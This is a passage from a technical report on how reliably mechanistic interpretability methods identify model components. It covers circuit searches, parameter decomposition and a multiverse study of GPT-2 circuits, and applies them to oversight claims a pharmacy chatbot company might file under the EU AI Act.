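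A small effect needs more careful interpretation. Suppose the model has two routes to the right dose and either is enough. Removing either one alone leaves accuracy at 94%, but removing both lowers it to 8%. The first route can therefore play a part in dosage answers even though removing it alone has no effect. The company should also remove components in combination before it tells an auditor that any of them is irrelevant.

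A claim about a shared core holds under fewer conditions. The company can say that certain edges appeared in at least 15 of 25 searches and that they preserve 97% of the model's accuracy in an edge-level test. The auditor can check the accuracy figure directly, but how often those edges appear may change with another search method. To call the core a dosage mechanism, the company must also show that removing it damages dosage answers more than other answers.

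A full edge list from one search should be trusted only as far as the tests it has passed. The number of edges and which ones appear can change with the sample of prompts or the settings, and in Mahale's comparison of published settings, such changes could also reverse the written conclusion. The absence of an edge is the riskiest detail to rely on. If no edge in the dosage circuit comes from the part of the model that processes the patient's age, an auditor shouldn't conclude that the model ignores age. The auditor could test this without a circuit by changing the age in the prompt and seeing whether the dose changes.

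## Dividing neurons and weights into modules

Engineers defined the boundaries of experts, attention heads and connections. A network may also work in units that cross those boundaries, such as a scattered group of neurons or a pattern of weights spread over several heads. If the pharmacy company says that such a unit calculates doses, someone had to decide which neurons or weights belong to it, and the model's answers may not show whether that choice is right.

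### One function, many divisions

In a model with two linear stages, the first multiplies the input x by a matrix A and the second multiplies the result by B, so y = BAx. For any invertible matrix G, we can replace A with GA and B with BG⁻¹. The output stays the same because BG⁻¹GA = BA, but the numbers passed between the stages change.

Suppose the inputs are a patient's weight x₁ and age x₂, in suitable units, and the dose is 3x₁ + x₂. In one version, the first stage passes both numbers on unchanged and the second applies B = (3, 1). A second version uses the matrix G with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The first stage then outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₂, and the second applies BG⁻¹ = (3, −2). The dose is 3(x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂, which is still 3x₁ + x₂.

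An analyst would label the first internal number "weight" in the first version and a blend of weight and age in the second. Ablation results also differ. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the dose is 4, and setting the first internal number to zero changes the dose to 1 in the first version and −2 in the second.

A ReLU between the stages would remove most of this freedom, leaving only the freedom to reorder and rescale neurons. But transformers contain pairs of matrices with no such function between them. An attention head compares tokens through the product of its query and key matrices, and passes information through the product of its value and output matrices. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that either pair can absorb any invertible matrix without changing the pair's product. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws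 in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, under conditions such as full rank, two sets of weights with the same function differ only by such matrices and the order of the heads. This result applies to a layer in which groups of heads share keys and values. In a head with 128 dimensions, each such matrix has 16,384 adjustable numbers.

Some common measurements depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training produced. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers multiplying an attention head's query weights by some factor and dividing its key weights by the same factor. With a factor of 10, the gradient for the query weights falls to a tenth and the gradient for the key weights rises tenfold, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though no head behaves differently. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels the factor, so a ranking based on that product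 would not change.

Training might still favour some versions over others. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with the same representations. Networks that tolerate random noise in their weights had less of this freedom. The dose example suggests why. If G multiplies both internal numbers by 100, a small error in B has 100 times the effect on the dose. However, rotating the two numbers does not change the average effect of such errors, so this robustness would rule out extreme choices of G but leave the rotation ambiguity that features also have.

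### What modular jets settle

An analyst who can read a network's internal values has more evidence. *Modular Jets for Supervised Pipelines* (Sanyal, 2025) defines a module's jet at an input as the module's output and a matrix describing how that output responds to small changes in the input. To estimate the matrix, the analyst changes the input slightly in several directions, records how the module's output changes, and fits a linear map from the input changes to the output changes.

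Jets distinguish the two versions of the dose model because raising the age by 0.1 leaves the first internal number unchanged in one version and raises it by 0.1 in the other. Sanyal proved that this works for any linear two-stage model with a single output, provided that the inputs vary in every direction and A has full row rank. If r numbers pass between the stages, accuracy alone leaves a family of factorisations with r² free parameters, or four in the dose example. If two models also have the same jets at that point, their A and B are identical, without even a difference in order or sign. The rank condition matters because, if the two internal numbers were always equal, B = (3, 1) and B = (2, 2) would give the same doses and the same jets.

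This result is limited because a jet includes the network's internal numbers, so the factorisation in one file can be read directly from it. The result gives no reason to expect the same factorisation from the next training run.

Sanyal's practical similarity score doesn't depend on the choice of G, because it compares the sets of input directions to which two modules respond, and A and GA respond to the same set. This fits the paper's informal definition, under which a linear change of the internal numbers is a trivial symmetry, but it means two modules can score 1 without holding the same quantities.

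The score also depends on the direction of the nudges. Sanyal compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, each with an error rate of about 11%. One reduced every 64-pixel image to the data's ten main directions of variation, and the other used a hidden layer of 32 neurons. Their similarity was 0.65 with nudges in random directions and 0.99999 with nudges confined to those ten directions. Sanyal concludes that the two behave almost identically along the ten directions.

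However, the second score was almost certain to be 1. The fitted response can only involve directions that the analyst nudged, and both modules typically responded to all ten, so the two sets of directions had to match even if the modules responded differently within them. Using too few nudges also pushes the score toward 1. In a separate check with random directions, the score was about 1.00 with 8 nudges and 0.63 with 64. An auditor who is told that two modules match should ask whether the nudges covered every input direction.

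### Grouping neurons by what they do

An analyst can also leave the neurons as they are and group those that do similar jobs, but "similar" can reasonably mean either that the same inputs activate them or that they have the same effect on the answer. Imagine three neurons in the pharmacy model. Neuron 1 is active on questions about children and lowers the dose. Neuron 2 is active on questions about kidney disease and also lowers the dose. Neuron 3 is active on questions about children and makes the model address a parent. Grouping by what activates them puts neurons 1 and 3 together, while grouping by effect puts neurons 1 and 2 together.

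*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) tested how much this choice matters. The study analysed 249 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Four "upstream" measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, for example by the covariance of their activations. Four "downstream" measures compared how neurons affect the outputs or the loss.

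For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score,

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²), summing over the groups c.

Here e_c is the share of all similarity that is between members of group c, and a_c is e_c plus half the share between members and outsiders. If four neurons form two pairs and are similar only within each pair, grouping them by pair gives Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, while putting all four in one group gives Q = 0.

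Groupings usually agreed well within each family of measures but hardly at all across the two. Lange and colleagues compared groupings only within the same layer of the same network, so differences in training seed can't explain the disagreement. Training reduced the gap between the families only slightly. Agreement among upstream measures emerged through training, but much of the agreement among downstream measures also appeared in 500 untrained networks. Agreement between methods is therefore not always a sign that the network has learned modules.

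A high score can also mislead. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, raised Q more than any other setting, but it did so by making neurons near-copies of each other, so the increase reflected redundancy rather than specialisation.

These were small networks on a simple task, and it isn't clear that recognising digits has natural parts. Lange and colleagues trained nine networks in each setting but didn't compare groupings between them, so the study doesn't show whether retraining would produce the same groups. For the pharmacy company, the main lesson is that "the dosage neurons" is an incomplete description. The company needs to identify neurons that respond to dosage questions if it wants to log them, and neurons that affect the answers if it wants to claim that it can disable dosage advice.

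### Splitting the weights into a sum

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It writes the network's full list of weights θ as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each component has a value for every weight. Two components can therefore share a neuron, and one component can extend over several heads or layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version in January 2025 and set three requirements. The components must sum to the original weights, the network should need few of them for any one input, and each should be simple.

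No single requirement is enough. If the components only have to sum to θ, the analyst can choose any P₁ and let P₂ be the remainder. If the network only has to use few components, the whole network can count as a single component. If the components only have to be simple, every individual weight can be its own component, but then each input needs an enormous number of them.

The January method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate each component's influence on the output. It keeps the k most influential components and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest. A penalty on the components' singular values pushes them towards low rank, so that each reads from and writes to few independent directions. In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the method recovered all five. The recovered vectors had an average cosine similarity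 of 0.998 to the true directions but were about 11% too short. Ordinary matrix factorisation could have found at most two components. However, the analyst has to choose k, and the results were very sensitive to that choice.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced k with a test of which pieces the network can do without. Each piece is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u. A small trained network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. Training multiplies every piece by a random number between its g and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises large values of g. Pieces with g = 0 must therefore be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

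This excludes answers that the earlier test would allow. If two pieces add +5 and −5 to an output, removing both changes nothing, so both could seem unimportant in a test that removes all unused pieces together. Removing only one changes the output by 5, and random removal will often reveal this.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter and applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters. Random removal can miss rare but very damaging combinations, so their adversarial method also searches for the worst combination of supposedly unimportant pieces and trains the decomposition to withstand it. This helps to exclude a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with one invented component for each training example and a remainder that makes the total match the original weights. Each invented component reproduces its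 own example perfectly, but switching on the others would disrupt the answer.

They also added a penalty on how often a piece is used, because a rank-one piece can still combine unrelated computations. For example, if uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ do unrelated work, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ still has rank one. If each use has full importance, counted as 1, the penalty for a piece used n times in a batch is n·log₂(1 + n), before scaling. The penalty is about 666 for a combined piece used 100 times, but totals about 567 for two pieces used 50 times each, so it favors separating them.

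The final decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 on each token. Many had recognisable roles. For example, one pair of query and key pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention. An analyst who attributed this behaviour only to the head where it is most visible would have missed the contribution of the others.

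### Do the same pieces come back?

The stochastic method gave the same answer across seeds on the toy network with features in shared dimensions. But on toy networks whose computations extend over two or three layers, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the results were sensitive to the seed, possibly because of unfavourable starting values.

The 2026 paper compares decompositions of the same language model produced with different seeds. For each piece in one decomposition, it finds the most similar piece in the other, then averages these similarities.

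| What the comparison covers | Average best similarity | Same measure before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that pieces write to | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Directions that pieces read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Pieces grouped into larger components | 0.32 | not reported |

The similarities are well above their starting values but far below what identical results would give. The figure for whole pieces is a strict measure because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their corresponding directions. If both directions matched at 0.7, the usual threshold for SAE features, the pieces would score only 0.49. As with SAE features, we can't tell from an average whether the company's dosage pieces are among the stable ones.

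The paper applies the same measure to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that use a dictionary of features to predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders scored 0.61 and 0.81 when trained on their usual objective, but only 0.35 and 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as the parameter method is. Training on the final output may therefore cause some of the instability.

The number of pieces was much more stable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available pieces. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting a piece as used if it was active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew. Only 2.7% of the pieces from the smallest run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for one type of transcoder. This is good evidence that the pieces don't keep splitting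 as more become available, but two runs can use the same number of pieces and still divide the weights differently.

None of these studies decomposes two language models that differ only in their training seed, so we don't know how similar the pieces would be after retraining.

### Does simplicity find modules or define them?

The two 2025 methods, which use different criteria, divided one toy model differently. The model computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, using one matrix to feed the neurons and another to read them out. Both methods split the first matrix into 100 parts, one per function. The attribution method also split the second matrix into about 100 parts, but the stochastic method found one block of 50 pieces that are always used together.

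Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the block is correct and blame the earlier result on a poor choice of k. Their decomposition does reproduce the network's computations more cleanly. But they were unsure beforehand which answer was right, even though they describe their toy models as having known mechanisms. When they raised the penalty on importance, the stochastic method also split the block into roughly one part per function. The output then matched the original less well, which is an objective reason to reject that setting.

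The 50 individual pieces within the block are arbitrary, and only their sum is fixed. If the block is written as UVᵀ, with the writing directions in U and the reading directions in V, it also equals (UG)(G⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible G. This is the same ambiguity as in y = BAx.

An advantage of rank as a measure of simplicity is that it is the same for a component P and for GP, so two versions of the dose model would get matching rank-one decompositions. The January method instead penalizes singular values, which change when an internal number is stretched, so it could select different components in two networks that compute the same function.

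Other choices have less justification. Both 2025 methods favour mechanisms that stay within one layer. The 2026 method needs a further step to group its pieces into components, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't carefully tune a setting used in that step. They say they have no principled general measure of a piece's simplicity, and they suspect that a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions.

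The removal test can prove a decomposition wrong, so to that extent the method discovers something about the network. In the language model, randomly removing unimportant pieces raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. A deliberate search found much more damaging combinations, with a divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing several pieces that the method marks as unimportant can therefore still wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit tiny interference from circuits that are otherwise idle. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals people would actually perform, but this makes "unimportant" depend partly on the intended use.

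A decomposed model can also match the original's outputs while computing them differently. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about a basketball player and a golfer. They warn that when a decomposition covers so little of what a model does, training can add new computation to the unused pieces. To discourage this, they replaced the weights in only some layers at a time, so the new pieces had to work with original weights in the other layers. They then returned to the original GPT-2 and suppressed the directions they had found, which made the correct sport much less likely. The company should test its dosage pieces in the original model too, not only in the decomposed one.

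Module boundaries are more a matter of definition. The penalties determine whether the company reports one dosage component or several, and two sensible penalties could give different counts. A better comparison would sum all the components that matter on dosage questions in each run and check whether the sums agree. If two runs have only divided the same block differently, the sums will match even when no individual components do. None of these studies reports that comparison for a language model.

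## Would two auditors report the same explanation?

An auditor's report rarely lists edges or weight components. It is more likely to contain a statement such as "the model works out the dose mainly in its late layers", and two circuits with almost no edges in common could still lead to the same statement. Mahale tested whether they do, considering two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software but choose different, defensible settings. If the analysts would contradict each other, an auditor has little reason to rely on either.

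### From settings to a statement

Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the IOI task and varied seven settings: the method for scoring edges, what replaces the activity of a removed edge, which corrupted prompts supply the replacement, the metric for judging a circuit, the threshold a circuit must reach on that metric, the prompt template and the seed. A specification is one choice for each of the seven settings. Mahale took the options from published implementations and registered the plan before running the main experiment.

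One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every run because of an error in the software library. Mahale excluded it instead of fixing it, since the study was also a test of the library. That left 15,840 specifications. No circuit reached the threshold for 8,279 of them, so 7,561 produced a result.

Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. A language model could have written more natural statements, but it would have added its own variation to the variation between circuits. The main version of the statement gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so nine statements are possible.

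The flip rate F is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements. If N specifications produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summing over the statements c.

The modal share π* is the share of specifications that give the most common statement. Suppose ten specifications split 6, 3 and 1 between three statements. Of the 45 pairs of specifications, 15 agree within the group of six and 3 agree within the group of three, so 27 disagree and F is 27/45, or 60%. The modal share is 6/10, also 60%, but the two can differ. If the split were 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the modal share would still be 60% but F would be 67%.

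### Early layers or late layers?

In the experiment, F was 73.2% and π* was 41.1%. Nine equally common statements would have given an F of about 89%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed". The second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% of specifications and contradicts the first about both where the computation happens and how much of the network is involved.

The cut-offs between the size classes don't explain this. Mahale tried nine other sets of cut-offs, and F stayed between 70% and 77%. Leaving size out of the statement still gave 57.3%.

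A regulator might try to solve the problem by prescribing one of the settings. The table gives the flip rate among pairs of specifications that share a setting.

| Setting held fixed | F |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement for removed activity | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

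No single rule would be enough. Prescribing both the replacement method and the corrupted prompts might achieve more than the table suggests, because their combination accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and size matters a great deal.

The seed hardly matters here because it only selects the prompts, and the scoring methods are otherwise deterministic. A new sample of prompts may add or remove some edges, but the statement changes only if the circuit moves to another group of layers or size class. Seeds can matter much more when the search starts from random values. Chen and colleagues trained their edge switches for IOI 20 times from different starting values, without penalising overlap. The circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

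The table can also understate a setting's effect. Suppose there are two seeds and two prompt templates, each numbered 1 and 2, and the statement is "early" when the seed and template numbers match and "late" when they differ. Changing only the seed would always reverse the statement. But having analysts share a seed would leave their rate of disagreement at about half, because their templates could still differ.

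### Ten edges against ten thousand

The threshold rule determined the circuit size for each specification, from 10 to 10,000 edges, and Mahale found that this distorted several of the overall figures. The next table compares only circuits of equal size and adds random circuits with the same number of edges.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | F, discovered circuits | F, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
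| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 928 | 43–57% | 0–14% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Across all pairs of equal size, F was 27.5%, or 27.1% for statements that mention only layers. Both rates are far below 73.2%, but the average is not typical of any circuit size. Most of the pairs were either ten-edge circuits, which disagreed 45% of the time, or 10,000-edge circuits, which never disagreed. For circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, F was about 46%, calculated from the published figures.

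They also show that the contradiction between early and late layers comes mainly from differences in circuit size. Every circuit with 5,000 or more edges (15% or 31% of GPT-2's 32,491) gave the same statement, which must be "early layers, distributed" given the totals. These circuits account for 87% of the specifications that gave that statement. Most of the "late layers, sparse" statements appear to come from circuits with only ten edges.

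The statement about the large circuits may not mean much. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more include all 156 attention heads and feedforward blocks, so they all produce the same statement. If the code counts components and divides the 12 layers into three equal groups, each group has 52 components, and the word "early" would come only from how the code breaks ties.

Before matching for size, the discovered circuits disagreed with one another more than random ones did (73.2% against 67.7%), but at equal sizes they disagreed less (27.5% against 42.3%), so the search is finding something about the model. This advantage is limited to circuits of up to 200 edges, because larger random circuits touch nearly every part of the model and so agree with one another.

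### Can a ten-edge circuit do the task?

Circuits with ten edges make up a third of the results, so it matters whether they can do the task. Average accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%. If an answer counts as correct when the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, 51% is about what guessing would give. Most ten-edge circuits are therefore failed explanations rather than rival ones, although the average could hide a few good circuits. Small size alone doesn't explain the failures, since Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that was right 86.7% of the time.

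These circuits probably passed because of a metric called comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much damage its removal does. It rejected only 13 of 3,960 specifications, while the other three metrics rejected between 63% and 78%, so more than half of the surviving specifications used comprehensiveness, although only a quarter of the original ones did. Removing a few edges can do great damage. When Chen and colleagues removed any two of their three edges from the full GPT-2, accuracy fell from 100% to about 31%. But edges can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it.

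Excluding the ten-edge circuits would raise the modal share to 61% and lower the flip rate to roughly 59%. Agreement would still be poor, and the majority statement would come mostly from the very large circuits.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. Chen and colleagues found two perfectly accurate IOI circuits that barely overlap. The circuits distribute their edges differently across the layers, especially the edges into the middle feedforward blocks. Mahale's code might still give both the same statement, since it only records which group of layers dominates.

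Auditors may get more consistent circuits if they require each circuit to reproduce all of the model's predictions on the prompts, not just the right answer. Chen and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to pick the right name, and 0.34 when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. However, some of the extra edges needed to meet the stricter requirement might have little to do with the task.

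### Do different circuits give the same answers?

A more basic objection to the flip rate is that Mahale's circuits may be interchangeable. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges worked about equally well on one another's inputs, which they called phantom specialisation. If the same is true of Mahale's circuits, the flip rate may only reflect which of many equivalent circuits a search happened to return.

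Mahale's reply is based on Cohen's kappa, which measures whether two circuits are right and wrong on the same examples more often than chance would predict. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a paper on image models, gives the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, P_o is the share of examples on which both circuits are right or both are wrong, and P_e is the share expected if their mistakes are unrelated. Two circuits that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of examples by chance. If they actually match on 91%, kappa is 0.5.

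Mahale's circuits matched on 60.3% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. Makou and colleagues, by contrast, report that pairs of circuits in their four larger models matched on 78% to 93% of examples.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The circuits of Makou and colleagues had average accuracies of 88% to 96% in those models, so pairs with unrelated mistakes would match on about 79% to 92% of examples. The kappa for their circuits could also be close to zero. The match rate is high mostly because both circuits are usually right, so the evidence for interchangeability has to come from the transfer tests and from swapping internal states.

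Kappa is also a poor test of interchangeability for very bad and very good circuits. Circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever edges they contain, and many of the ten-edge circuits probably do guess. A perfect circuit has a kappa of exactly zero with any imperfect one. For two perfect circuits, such as the two from Chen and colleagues, the formula gives 0/0 even though they never disagree. Even between these extremes, two circuits could use the same mechanism but lack different minor edges and so fail on different examples, which would lower their kappa.

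Mahale's result does show that the circuits rarely share mistakes. This would matter to the pharmacy company if it used a circuit to predict which questions the full model gets wrong, because another analyst's circuit would predict different ones. But the result doesn't establish that the circuits work differently. A better test of that would copy internal states between prompts, as Makou and colleagues did, and check whether the same swaps have the same effects in both circuits.

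The two studies also differ in ways that could produce a real conflict. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in Pythia models, and Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, a standard that many of Mahale's circuits would fail. Makou and colleagues found their circuits with ACDC, while Mahale used faster, gradient-based methods. When Makou and colleagues tried one such method, it needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to keep half the model's accuracy.

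Makou and colleagues mainly varied the wording of the prompts and kept the settings fixed, while Mahale varied the settings. In one check, however, Makou and colleagues replaced the removed activity with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, and accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. Two analysts who chose different replacement values could therefore each find a circuit that does well on their own test and reject the other's.

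Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, with 924 combinations of search settings and three seeds instead of five, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The repeat would show whether the disagreement extends to a second model. It keeps the task and the other settings, so it would not by itself show whether analysts who insist on accurate circuits agree more often.

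### A rule for filing explanations

Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement at tolerance α only if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

The company would list the settings a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each option, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and calculate π* over the whole list. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. All six versions of the statement failed at all three tolerances. The vaguest version, which allowed only two answers, came closest, with a modal share of 72.9%, but it flipped for 39.5% of pairs.

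Two auditors could still disagree despite a passing result. If 80% of specifications give one statement and the rest all give another, two auditors who choose specifications at random will disagree about 32% of the time. Even at the strictest tolerance, they could disagree almost 10% of the time.

The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but someone still has to decide which ones go on the list. Suppose the company adds ten slight variants of the majority specifications to the ten that split 6, 3 and 1. If all ten variants give the majority statement, that statement now has 16 of 20 specifications. The modal share rises from 60% to 80% and the flip rate falls from 60% to 35%, so the statement passes at a tolerance of 20%, although nobody has learned anything about the model. The company could also leave out options that give awkward answers.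 Requiring a citation makes it harder to invent options, but doesn't prevent near-duplicates or omissions.

The same example shows that adding options can lower the flip rate as well as raise it, depending on which statements they produce. This casts doubt on Mahale's conclusion that 73.2% is a lower limit on the flip rate across all defensible settings. Mahale infers this limit from the fact that the software lacks at least one defensible way of replacing removed activity.

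A complete list of settings may not be possible anyway, because few analysts would think to include the order in which ACDC checks the attention heads in each layer. ACDC checks them in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues changed only this order and found IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every circuit.

Psychologists developed this kind of study, called a multiverse analysis, to find out how reasonable choices in handling data affect a result. According to *IPMAN* (2026), researchers disagree about what it can show. Most use it to learn about the choices and argue against treating the collection of results as the finding. Reporting the modal share does treat the collection that way, because it gives each specification equal weight. On the more cautious reading, the most useful result in Mahale's study is that changing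 the metric affects the statement more than changing any other single setting, and the 41.1% mainly describes one particular list of specifications.

Agreement can also be uninformative. "The model uses its layers to process the prompt" would have a modal share of 100%. The statement about early layers would too if the company allowed only circuits with 10,000 edges, even though random circuits of that size agree just as well. The rule would be safer if it also required a circuit to perform the task and the statement to be more stable than one based on random circuits of the same size.

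### What the AI Act asks for

Mahale wrote the statements to fit Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers technical documentation, and Article 86, which covers explanations to individuals. Neither mentions circuits or any other account of a network's internal parts.

Point 2(b) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists "general logic" among the design specifications, along with the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and the system's intended goal. Developers decide these things and can write them down without looking inside the trained network. Point 2(e), which Mahale also cites, requires an assessment of human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its outputs. Point 3 covers similar measures under monitoring and control. A provider could probably meet these requirements with a description of the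 design, test results and clear guidance for users. A circuit could support such a description, but the text doesn't require one.

Article 86 has even less to do with circuit analysis. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask what role the system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Someone who was denied benefits would learn little from being told that the model relied on its early layers.

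The flip rate therefore applies only if a company chooses to support its filing with a circuit or a regulator later asks for one. It doesn't measure how much the filings required by law would disagree. A regulator could still ask for a circuit, because the technical standards that would spell out the requirements are late.

The delay is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the documentation requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use Annex III lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product safety laws in Annex I. Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before then.

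The pharmacy company would first have to find out whether its chatbot is high-risk. If the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the documentation requirements will apply from August 2028. Article 86 would not apply on that basis, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

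## What each kind of oversight claim needs

The AI Act doesn't require evidence about a model's internal parts, so the pharmacy company can choose what to claim about expert 17. Its choice determines how much it has to prove. Only some of the five kinds of claim in the table depend on a unique account of how the model divides its work.

| Claim | What must be identifiable, and up to what | Test that would show it |
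|---|---|---|
| Effect: changing this component changes this behaviour in this model | The average effect of one fully specified change, up to sampling error | Make the change on new prompts from a stated population |
| Location: this component does this job | The component or group that does the job, up to how a group divides the work internally | Repeat the search with other seeds and settings, look for rivals, and check unrelated tasks |
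| Persistence: the same holds after fine-tuning or retraining | A quantity that both models share, up to renumbering of components | Repeat the original test on the new model |
| Monitoring: this signal predicts bad behaviour well enough to act on | The rates of misses and false alarms, up to any change of signal that leaves the flags the same | Use labelled conversations that played no part in choosing the signal |
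| Absence: no other part does it, or the model lacks the property | Every pathway that could produce the behaviour, because all accounts that fit the evidence must agree that no other exists | Remove the known pathway and try hard to bring the behaviour back |

### Changing a component

An effect claim needs a well-defined intervention, and "switching off expert 17" could mean several. The company could set the expert's output to zero, so that only three experts contribute to a token instead of four. It could block the expert in the router, so that the next-ranked expert takes its place. It could also replace the expert's output with its average over ordinary text. Suppose accuracy on dosage questions falls from 90% to 70% with the first method and to 88% with the second. Both figures can be right, because the first reflects how much a missing contribution harms performance and the second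 reflects how well another expert fills in.

The average effect has a single value once the company has specified the layer, the method and the population of prompts. Like the earlier statements about removing a circuit's edges, the claim doesn't need a unique decomposition, but it covers only this model and this kind of prompt.

### Saying where the job is done

A location claim needs more than a successful intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's activations along a direction that seemed to carry a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. But a change along a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect, so the first result had not established which direction the model uses.

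The company should therefore also remove other experts and test the model on other subjects. If removing expert 17 lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on dosage questions and by 19 on questions about train times, the expert does something more general than handling dosage.

It also needs prompts that separate dosage from whatever usually accompanies it. Joshi and colleagues discuss a type of autoencoder that provably recovers concepts from pairs of texts in which the concepts vary. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, even this method can't recover them separately. Likewise, if every dosage question in the company's test mentions a drug, expert 17 might be responding to drugs instead of dosage. Prompts such as "Who makes ibuprofen?" and "How much flour do I need for two loaves?" would help distinguish these explanations.

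The company can also name a group, such as experts 17, 22 and 40, if every analysis picks out the same three.

### After fine-tuning or retraining

The company can repeat its original tests on expert 17 after fine-tuning. If it trains from scratch instead, its claim has to be about a quantity that doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered, such as the share of dosage questions that the best group of four experts would catch.

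One successful retest supports a claim about one new model, but a claim about future models in general needs retests on several independently trained models. Few companies can afford to train several at full size. Smaller models would cost less, but the company would then have to argue that the result also holds for large ones. A regulator can avoid the problem by writing the test and the required score into the rule and making the company pass the test before each release.

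### Using a signal as a monitor

Suppose the company finds a signal that predicts dangerous dosage advice and builds a monitor on it. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 contain such advice, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the harmless ones, which adds 999 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read 1,094 conversations to find the 95 bad ones. Whether this is good enough depends on the number of reviewers and the harm from the five misses, not on whether the signal is one of the model's "real" features.

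The error rates have to come from new data, since an analyst who tries thousands of features will find some that fit the first dataset by luck. The sample also has to contain enough bad examples. If the monitor caught 95 out of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no detector only needs variables to be identifiable up to an affine transformation, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shifting. The earlier example with dosage z₁ and age z₂ shows why. In terms of the rotated blends u₁ and u₂, the rule "flag if z₁ > 1" becomes "flag if u₁ + u₂ > 1.41" and flags exactly the same conversations. Affine identifiability isn't enough for an analyst who wants to edit dosage without affecting age, because changing u₁ alone changes both. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for individually identified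 variables for editing knowledge, but they think the right subspace may be enough for steering.

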